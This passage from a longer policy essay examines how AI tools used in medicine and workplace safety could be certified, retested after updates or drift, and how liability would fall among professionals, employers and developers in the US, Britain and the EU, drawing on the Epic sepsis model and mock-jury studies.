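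Identifying them is still useful if someone then checks their work. Doctors also have little reason to keep up steadily when the exam is ten years away. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reports that about three-quarters started the process in the ninth year, and proposes a shorter annual test focused on recent advances. Main and Anderson cite a more recent study in which stricter education rules moved doctors only from the 50th to the 54th percentile on the recertification exam, with no demonstrated benefit to patients.

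### What changes in a tool that cannot forget

If a developer stops changing a model, it will do as well on the same questions next year as it does today, apart from any randomness in its answers. It therefore has no skill fade, which is the main reason to retest first-aiders. But its knowledge goes out of date, as a person's does. In November 2018, OSHA stopped requiring crane operators to have a certificate for each lifting capacity. A language model trained only on earlier texts might still give a contractor the old rule, and an examiner would catch the error only by updating the questions.

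Few AI tools stay unchanged. A supplier may replace the model over the internet without its customers doing anything. An employer may add "keep it to one page" to the standing instructions of a tool that drafts risk assessments, and the drafts may then leave out the less common hazards. A hospital may connect its prescribing tool to a different drug database. In the last two cases, the model is still the one that passed the test, but the system around it has changed. A certificate therefore has to identify the instructions and connected tools as well as the model.

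A tool's performance can also change without anyone modifying the tool, because its inputs, users or surroundings have changed. This is called drift. The person detector on a refuse truck might start missing workers after the crew switch to darker winter jackets or the camera lens gets scratched. No supplier would announce this, because the supplier hasn't changed the tool.

Fixing drift usually means changing the tool. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) notes that, to deal with drift in the data, developers frequently retrain tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each retraining may fix the drift, but it creates a version that nobody has tested in use.

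### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning about relying on a supplier's test results also concerns sepsis. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a tool in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool.

Researchers often measure such tools by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1. The figures for the first version come from Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, and those for the second from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation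 of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*:

| | Epic's own AUROC | AUROC in outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 overall; 0.54–0.72 across nine hospitals |
| Version 2 (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 across four health systems |

In a 2021 evaluation at the University of Michigan, version 1 caught a third of sepsis cases at the alert threshold the researchers used. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

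Epic may have calculated its figures correctly. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so its correct alerts could include patients whom doctors had already started to treat. The tool also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

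None of this shows that the model got worse over time. Hospitals relied on results from other places, based on another definition of the disease. They needed to test the tool when they installed it, because a renewal test a year later would have come too late. A rule that treats a new site as a change to the system would require a test at installation.

Version 2 is much better, partly because each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits, and version 2 beat version 1 at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to flag patients with a score of 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could flag only those with 37 or more. A certificate that set one national threshold would suit neither. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at thresholds set to catch 60% of cases did not develop sepsis.

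In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, but more than 100 still used version 1. A certificate that named the model without specifying a version would have covered both. The slow changeover also shows the danger of making updates too difficult, since an old version can be worse for patients than an untested new one.

### An annual licence for a tool that changes monthly

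The medical proposals favour an annual licence, which requires a tool to be retested every year. This is simple to enforce, because everyone knows when the retest is due and nobody has to argue about whether anything important has changed. But software can change a lot between annual tests.

Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts construction risk assessments and releases a new version on the first of each month. A licensing board tests the January version, grants a one-year licence, and tests the following January's version before renewing it. Builders use the tool 1,000 times a month. In May, an update meant to shorten the drafts also makes them omit overhead power lines. In September, another update happens to fix this.

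| Version in use | Did the board test it? | Does it mention power lines? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Yes | Yes |
| February, March, April | No | Yes |
| May, June, July, August | No | No |
| September, October, November, December | No | Yes |
| Following January | Yes | Yes |

The board never tested 11 of the year's 12 versions, and those 11 produced 11,000 of the 12,000 risk assessments. If 2% of the jobs were near power lines, the four faulty versions left the danger out of about 80 assessments. The tool passed both of its tests, so the board would have no reason to suspect a fault.

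Checking the tool's ordinary work would help less than it seems, because the 3/*n* count starts again after every material change. Suppose reviewers read 250 assessments a month and find no serious mistakes all year. If the tool stayed the same, those 3,000 cases would put the upper limit on its serious error rate at 0.1%. If it changed materially every month, each version would have only 250 cases and a limit of 1.2%.

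### Testing after each change

Alternatively, each change to the tool could require a new test. In the example, the board would test the May version before builders could use it, and would find the fault if the test cases included a power line. But if a full test with real users took six weeks, the supplier would have the next version ready before the result arrived. Either the supplier would have to release updates less often, or the board would need a quicker test.

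Because the tool is software, the board could test a new version more quickly by running it and the old version on the same 1,000 private cases and having a program compare the hazards they list. If the lists matched in 970 cases, experts would need to read only the other 30. This comparison can't find faults that both versions share, or problems that appear only when hurried people use the tool, so the board would still need the full test for larger changes.

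Someone also has to decide which changes are large enough to require renewal. A new underlying model clearly is and a new button colour clearly isn't, but one added line of instructions could be either. If the employer wrote that line, the supplier may not know about it. An update can also make the users' training out of date.

American device regulation can settle some of these questions in advance. Changes to an approved medical device generally require another submission to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

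The FDA set out what it expects in non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The guidance also has a section on version control, which the agency added when it first finalised the text in 2024 (RAPS, 2024).

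The maker of a tool that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one model of camera might plan to retrain it for a second. The plan would say how many new photographs the maker will collect, who will label them, and what share of diseased eyes the retrained tool must detect before release. If the tool reached that figure, the maker could release it without a new submission. If the maker then offered the tool for children, which the plan didn't mention, it would probably need a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs one.

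Such plans let makers fix known weaknesses quickly, but the FDA approves the method without seeing each resulting version. The maker tests its own updates, so the plan's precision matters a lot. For example, a plan that allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last would let a tool's detection rate drop from 90% to 78% over 12 updates. Comparing every version with a fixed minimum would be safer.

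A plan also works only for changes that the maker can describe beforehand. This is realistic for adding a second camera but much harder for a general-purpose language model, because its developer may not know what the next version will be good or bad at until after training it.

Most makers of AI devices have not used these plans. A study of devices from 2023 to 2025 called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*. Perhaps many makers rarely update their devices or find it easier to apply again. The FDA's priorities for 2026 include final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general and new frameworks for evaluating performance in use, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

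### Waiting for performance to fall

The remaining trigger is a drop in measured performance. Only this one of the three responds directly to drift, and it works even if nobody knows what has changed. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that hospitals keep validating medical AI on their own patients for as long as they use it, and fine-tune it when necessary. The fine-tuned model would be a new version, so fine-tuning should also count as a change.

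*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitoring at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine American hospitals. The researchers ran version 2 of Epic's model for more than five months without showing its scores to clinicians. They kept the model unchanged, calculated its accuracy every week and detected no drift. This is reassuring about those months, but it can't show how a new disease or a change in treatment would affect the model.

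The same study shows how much a performance trigger depends on the measure. The model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The unit being scored can matter even more. At Emory, Wong and colleagues found that version 2 scored 0.90 when they judged it once per hospital visit, but only 0.76 when they judged each of its many predictions during the stay. If a certificate required a score above 0.8, the same model would pass on the first measure and fail on the second, so the certifier has to choose the measure before monitoring begins.

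A tool in use can also distort its own results. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The alert would then be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Running the tool silently avoids this, but a hospital can't do that while also using the tool for care.

Most safety work produces much less data than a hospital does. Suppose an expert audits 50 AI-drafted risk assessments a month, and the tool normally makes a serious omission in 2% of them, or about one a month. If its error rate doubled, the expert would expect to find two. But two or more would occur by chance in about 26% of months even at the old rate, so a single bad month would prove little. After six months, the expert would expect 12 omissions instead of six, and that many would occur by chance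 only about 2% of the time at the old rate. But a supplier that updated the tool every month would have replaced it six times by then.

Updates should be tested before release to catch sudden faults, while monitoring suits problems that build up slowly or that the test cases didn't include. A serious accident or near miss should prompt a retest, even before monitoring statistics show a problem. An annual test is still useful as a backstop, because a supplier may not report a change and an employer may stop auditing. It should use recent cases and current instructions from the places where people use the tool, as well as the rules now in force, because an unchanged model would get the same score on last year's questions.

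## Who is accountable when a certified person relies on an uncertified system

Retesting a tool after an accident may protect people in the future, but the person who was hurt will want compensation, and regulators will want to know whom to hold responsible. When a certified person has relied on an uncertified system, four kinds of accountability may apply, and they can fall on different people.

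Professional discipline lets a licensing or certifying body restrict someone's work or take away their credential. Civil liability makes those who carelessly cause harm pay for it. Employers have a regulatory duty to control risks at work, and the state can punish a breach even if nobody gets hurt. Product liability makes a supplier pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that the supplier was careless.

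| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The individual, before a state board (doctors) or a private certifier (most safety specialists) | The individual, before the General Medical Council (doctors) or a professional body (safety advisers) | The individual, under national rules |
| Civil liability | The careless professional and their firm; workers' compensation usually replaces claims against the injured worker's own employer | The careless professional and their firm, and the injured worker's own employer if it was negligent | Varies by country; in Germany, accident insurance largely replaces claims against the employer |
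| Employer's regulatory duty | The employer, under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | The employer and other duty-holders, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | The employer, under national laws that implement Directive 89/391 |
| Product liability | The supplier, under state law; the position of software is unsettled | The producer, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987; the position of stand-alone software is unclear | The producer, including software developers, under Directive 2024/2853 |

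Discipline and fines don't compensate anyone. The injured person depends on insurance or on a successful claim.

Product liability is changing fastest. The new European directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the tool was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Under the directive's preamble, however, information is not a product, so a court may have to decide whether a bad risk assessment is a fault in the software or just bad information. A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in 2025, when she let a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot service, go ahead over the design of its app but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed.

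Congress has proposals but no law on the subject. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes a bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. Under another draft, an organisation that "substantially modif[ies]" a system could be liable as if it had developed it. This could affect an employer that rewrites a tool's standing instructions, if doing so counts as substantial modification.

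Contracts can then shift the cost, since a supplier's terms may require the customer to indemnify it, or reimburse it for claims. In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides liability among doctors, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that patients are safe only if everyone is accountable for their own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*), though its members would also benefit financially if others shared the liability.

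### The employer as duty-holder

British safety law puts the main responsibility on whoever creates a risk. HSE calls this its central principle, because those people "are best placed to manage and control that risk". The 1974 Act sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so HSE can apply it to AI without a new law. An employer that adopts an AI tool can't hand over its duty to the tool's maker or to a certified employee. If HSE prosecutes, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

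Under Directive 89/391, European employers similarly remain responsible for safety when they bring in outside experts. American employers have more room to defend themselves, since OSHA generally has to show that they knew about the hazard or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

The duty-holder rule suits AI quite well. The employer usually chooses the tool and decides how much time people have to check its output, so the employer can prevent many errors that the user can't. But a firm with five employees can't realistically measure how often a language model misses a hazard, so it is legally responsible for a risk it lacks the information to control.

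HSE wants AI risk to eventually be managed "in the same way as any other risk". It is also studying how "cognitive offloading", in which people leave some of their thinking to a machine, affects performance in major hazard industries. The results could help employers show whether the checks they rely on are effective.

### What medical boards expect of doctors

In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. According to Law360, it treats "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" as a violation of a doctor's professional duties.

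By that standard, a doctor who accepts an AI's answer without thinking has broken the rules even if the answer is right, while one who considers it carefully and is still misled may deserve no punishment. This is a sensible basis for discipline, which is about conduct, but it doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. The policy is also nonbinding, as JD Supra points out, though FSMB represents the boards that discipline doctors.

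The rule is hard to apply when the doctor never sees the output. In May 2026 FSMB set up a group to deal with this (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". It will review the evidence, state pilot schemes and existing law, examine business models such as AI services sold directly to patients, and look for gaps in regulation. It will then recommend practices for boards, covering supervision, consent, record-keeping and the standard of care for AI tools. The announcement does not include a deadline.

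### Utah's draft law

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy aims to write "a rule that puts responsibility where the real decision was made", according to its *Policy Work*. On 24 November 2026 it posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes the draft's main provisions. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone".

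The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what a system does before a clinician decides:

| Class | What the system does | Where it may operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | Generally |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
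| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

Much depends on the meaning of "meaningful review". A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes:

- spot checks on some of the outputs
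- review that happens once the patient already has the output
- confirmation merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- arrangements in which a clinician's silence counts as approval
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or short of information

Doctronic's prescription pilot would pass this test only in its first stage, before doctors switch to reviewing renewals after they are issued. The last item on the list would also disqualify an overloaded reviewer whose signature means little. The test is much more precise than the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers have the "necessary competence".

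Hospitals would have to record each tool's version, its class, the patients it is for, who may act on its output, whom to tell when it fails, and who answers legal claims. They could not make using a tool a condition of employment, which would give some protection to clinicians who distrust it.

Liability for a tool's mistake would depend on whether a clinician reviewed its output. Using AI, or declining to use it, would not in itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have taken proper care, unless something visible in the system could reasonably have alerted them to the mistake. The patient could overturn this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake.

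Suppose a tool recommends a drug dose and displays the adult patient's weight as 7 kilograms. Any doctor should notice, so the presumption wouldn't help one who didn't. If the tool instead used an outdated table and produced a plausible dose, with nothing on the screen to suggest a fault, the law would probably protect the doctor. Unfortunately, a tool that shows less of its working therefore gives its user a better defence. But hospitals and developers get no such protection, even for how they choose, set up or monitor a tool, so a hospital would still have a reason to avoid opaque ones.

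The draft is stricter about systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. It treats whoever controls such a system as a healthcare provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers include developers and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to put the system into use, change its settings or switch it off, which could include a hospital. The patient could recover the full amount from any of them. If a court awarded $1 million and the developer was mostly at fault but bankrupt, a hospital that also controlled the system might have to pay it all. The state's temporary agreements could not waive malpractice liability. Like Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the draft shifts responsibility to organisations when a system acts on its own.

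Under the draft, a patient harmed by an assistive tool could find it harder to get compensation. If the error was undetectable, the draft would presume the clinician blameless, which is fair to the clinician, but the rule that treats developers as providers would not apply. The patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless in choosing or running the tool, or that the tool was legally defective.

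### Can a professional safely disagree with the tool?

In the United States, a jury would often decide whether a reasonable professional should have caught an error. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested how people might judge radiologists who work with AI. In their first experiment, described in the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Each participant read one of five versions, which either didn't involve AI or gave different information about what the AI had found and how often it was wrong.

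Nonalgorithmic gives the results for the 652 people who read about the brain bleed. When the story didn't involve AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed but the radiologist missed it, 72.9% did. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, 48.8% did. If the groups were about equal, each had about 130 people, so the differences have margins of error of about 11 or 12 percentage points.

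In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. When the radiologist read the scan once, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it twice. Recording an independent answer first may therefore protect professionals in court as well as their judgement.

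The experiments are less reassuring when the AI makes the same error as the radiologist. In the first experiment in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for missing a problem if the AI had also missed it than if the AI had caught it. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when both miss the problem.

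Fear of blame can also affect the work. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes an earlier study in which radiologists agreed with an AI more often, and made more errors of both kinds, when they knew its interpretation would stay in the patient's file. The researchers suggested fear as the reason. A permanent record helps investigators, but it may make people more reluctant to disagree with the tool.

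*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment, on treatment decisions. It described a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The sample included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

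| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The published text has 60.07 for the German doctors' highest rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

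All three groups rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give a standard dose as more reasonable than one who rejected it. But the doctor who rejected that advice also gave a nonstandard dose, so the lower rating could reflect the dose, the rejection, or both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose, whether or not it was standard. The German results were less consistent. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, no group clearly preferred a doctor who accepted or rejected it.

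The American result agrees with that of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which surveyed 2,000 adults. But the newer analysis excluded nearly half of its American participants, mainly for not finishing or for failing attention checks. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and experts and discuss the case with each other.

None of these experiments varied whether an outside body had approved the tool. In the chemotherapy case, the tool was the hospital's routine system, and jurors might be harsher on someone who used an unapproved chatbot. Certification could still make it safer for professionals to disagree with a tool by producing a reliable error rate. If the tool often gave false alarms, a professional could then show a jury that ignoring one of its alarms had been reasonable.

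### An inspector, a scaffold and a missing guardrail

Suppose a roofing firm hires a consultancy to inspect a scaffold. The consultancy's certified inspector photographs the scaffold and asks an AI tool to list the defects. No outside body has approved the tool for this work. The tool misses a gap in the guardrail on the top level. The inspector checks the items on the list, doesn't climb up to look for other defects, and signs the report. The next day a roofer falls through the gap and breaks his back.

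In the United States, the certifier could discipline the inspector for signing off an inadequate inspection. The roofer would get workers' compensation from his employer's insurance but usually couldn't sue the employer for more. He could sue the consultancy if a court found that it owed him a duty of care. OSHA could cite the roofing firm, which must have a competent person check the scaffold for visible defects before each shift. The consultancy's report from the previous day would not meet that requirement.

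In Britain, the roofer could sue both firms, though under a 2013 change in the law he would usually have to prove negligence, not just a breach of safety regulations. Employers must carry insurance for such claims, so there should be money to pay him. HSE could prosecute either firm. It could also prosecute the inspector, because employees have a legal duty to take reasonable care of other people affected by their work.

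In the EU, national law would determine the roofer's compensation, and hiring an expert would not relieve the roofing firm of its duty as his employer. If the tool reached the market after 9 December 2026, he could also bring a claim against its developer under the new product liability rules.

The developer would have a decent defence under any of these systems. It could argue that the tool only supplied information, or that the real cause was the inspector's failure to look at the top level. It might also have instructed customers, in its terms of use, to verify every result. Those terms could limit what the consultancy recovers, but the roofer never agreed to them.

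Under present rules, the tool's lack of certification matters little. No law required approval, so using the tool was not a breach in itself. A court would ask whether a careful inspector would have relied on photographs and a list. If the consultancy had never tested the tool, that would be evidence against the consultancy, but certification would do little to excuse an inspector who had not looked at the top level.

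The result would be less clear if the tool had missed a hairline crack that showed up in the photographs but that no ordinary inspector would have seen, because the inspector might then have done nothing wrong. Apart from insurance, the roofer's best hope might be a product claim, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that such claims are difficult because it is hard to prove what caused an error when nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

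If regulators licensed AI as a practitioner, the outcome would depend on whether the licence covered advisory tools. The Cicero Institute's medical bill exempts most of them, and a similar law for construction might not change the roofer's position. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that, under the bill, "a provider–patient relationship exists" when a patient relies on a service that needs a licence. A licensed inspection service would presumably owe the roofer a comparable duty, and its regulator could suspend it everywhere after the fall.

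Certifying the tool as equipment would make the consultancy's choice easier to judge. If the law required a certificate, using a tool without one would be a breach, or at least strong evidence of carelessness. If the certificate covered only scaffolds photographed from every level, the consultancy would be responsible for using the tool with fewer pictures. But suppose the tool was certified to miss no more than one guardrail gap in 100, and the inspector used it correctly. A single miss wouldn't show that the tool was defective, because the certificate allows for some misses. The roofer might need evidence from hundreds of other inspections to prove that the error rate was higher than certified.

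If only people were certified, the inspector and the consultancy would be the obvious ones to hold accountable. This is simple, and it is mostly fair in the guardrail case, because the inspector could have prevented the fall by climbing a ladder. But in the hairline crack case, it would punish someone who could not have known, while the developer, who could correct the fault for every customer, would have little legal reason to do so.

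Supporters of liability and measured results would want the developer to pay its share without requiring the tool to be approved beforehand. This would work best if the tool recorded which version it ran and what the inspector gave it. The roofer would still need to win his case or settle before the money ran out.

### Would a certificate protect the roofer or the supplier?

The best argument for certifying the tool is that it would prevent some roofers' falls. A test with real scaffolds might reveal that the tool often misses guardrail gaps, and the developer would then have to fix it or sell it for another use. Certification can also help people who do get hurt. The new European directive lets courts presume that a product was defective if it violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Without such requirements, the injured person can't use this presumption.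 A certifier's records of tests and versions could also provide evidence that a worker couldn't afford to produce.

Critics can reply that suppliers often want approval because it protects them in court. American medical devices are the clearest example. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's premarket approval, its most demanding review, blocked most claims under state law about the device's safety. Patients harmed by such devices can still sue if the maker broke federal requirements, but they usually can't argue that the approved design was unsafe.

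Only some kinds of approval give this protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an earlier one, the route most medical AI takes. American courts also commonly treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence in the supplier's favour, not as a complete defence. Legislators can therefore choose how much protection a certificate gives.

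Some bills give suppliers more protection from liability. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 292* creates a defence against product liability for automated driving systems that meet certain state-of-the-art standards, and limits the kinds of claims people can bring against some manufacturers and developers. The Cicero Institute's model bill gives companies in its provisional stage a liability "safe harbor" if they are in substantial compliance. The least is known about a system at that stage, so patients would help produce the evidence while having weaker claims if the system harmed them. Utah's clinical draft is better because it allows trials without waiving malpractice liability.

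A certificate could therefore prevent injuries and still leave more people uncompensated. Suppose, hypothetically, that an uncertified tool contributes to 20 injuries a year and 16 of the injured are compensated. Certification reduces the injuries to 12, but only six of the injured are compensated because of the legal defence that comes with it. The number left without compensation rises from four to six. Lawmakers could keep the safety benefit, which comes from the testing, without granting the defence that reduces compensation.

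They would also have to decide whether the certifier can be sued. A French company, PIP, sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone while holding a European certificate. After PIP went bankrupt, women with the implants sued its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court rejected one claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the certifier liable to other women in 2021. A certifier that cannot be held liable for carelessness has less reason to check thoroughly, but one that could be liable for every failure might refuse to certify new tools.

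Insurance would help injured people more than a certificate alone. *Policy on deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024), from CPME, which represents European doctors, calls for encouraging AI insurance. A regulator could go further and make insurance a condition of certification, so that people harmed by a system could still claim compensation if its developer went bankrupt.

British law offers another model. In 1959 the House of Lords rejected a worker's claim against his employer after a metal chip from a defective tool blinded him in one eye. The employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have known about the fault. Parliament changed the rule ten years later. If an employee is injured by a defect in equipment that the employer provided for its business, and the defect was someone else's fault, the law now treats the employer as negligent too. The employee can claim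 from the employer, which can then try to recover the money from the maker. It is unclear whether this covers software that gives advice, and it wouldn't help the roofer against his own employer, since the consultancy supplied the tool. A version written for AI could also cover tools that contractors use, so that an injured worker would not have to work out whether the decisive mistake came from the person, the employer or the software.
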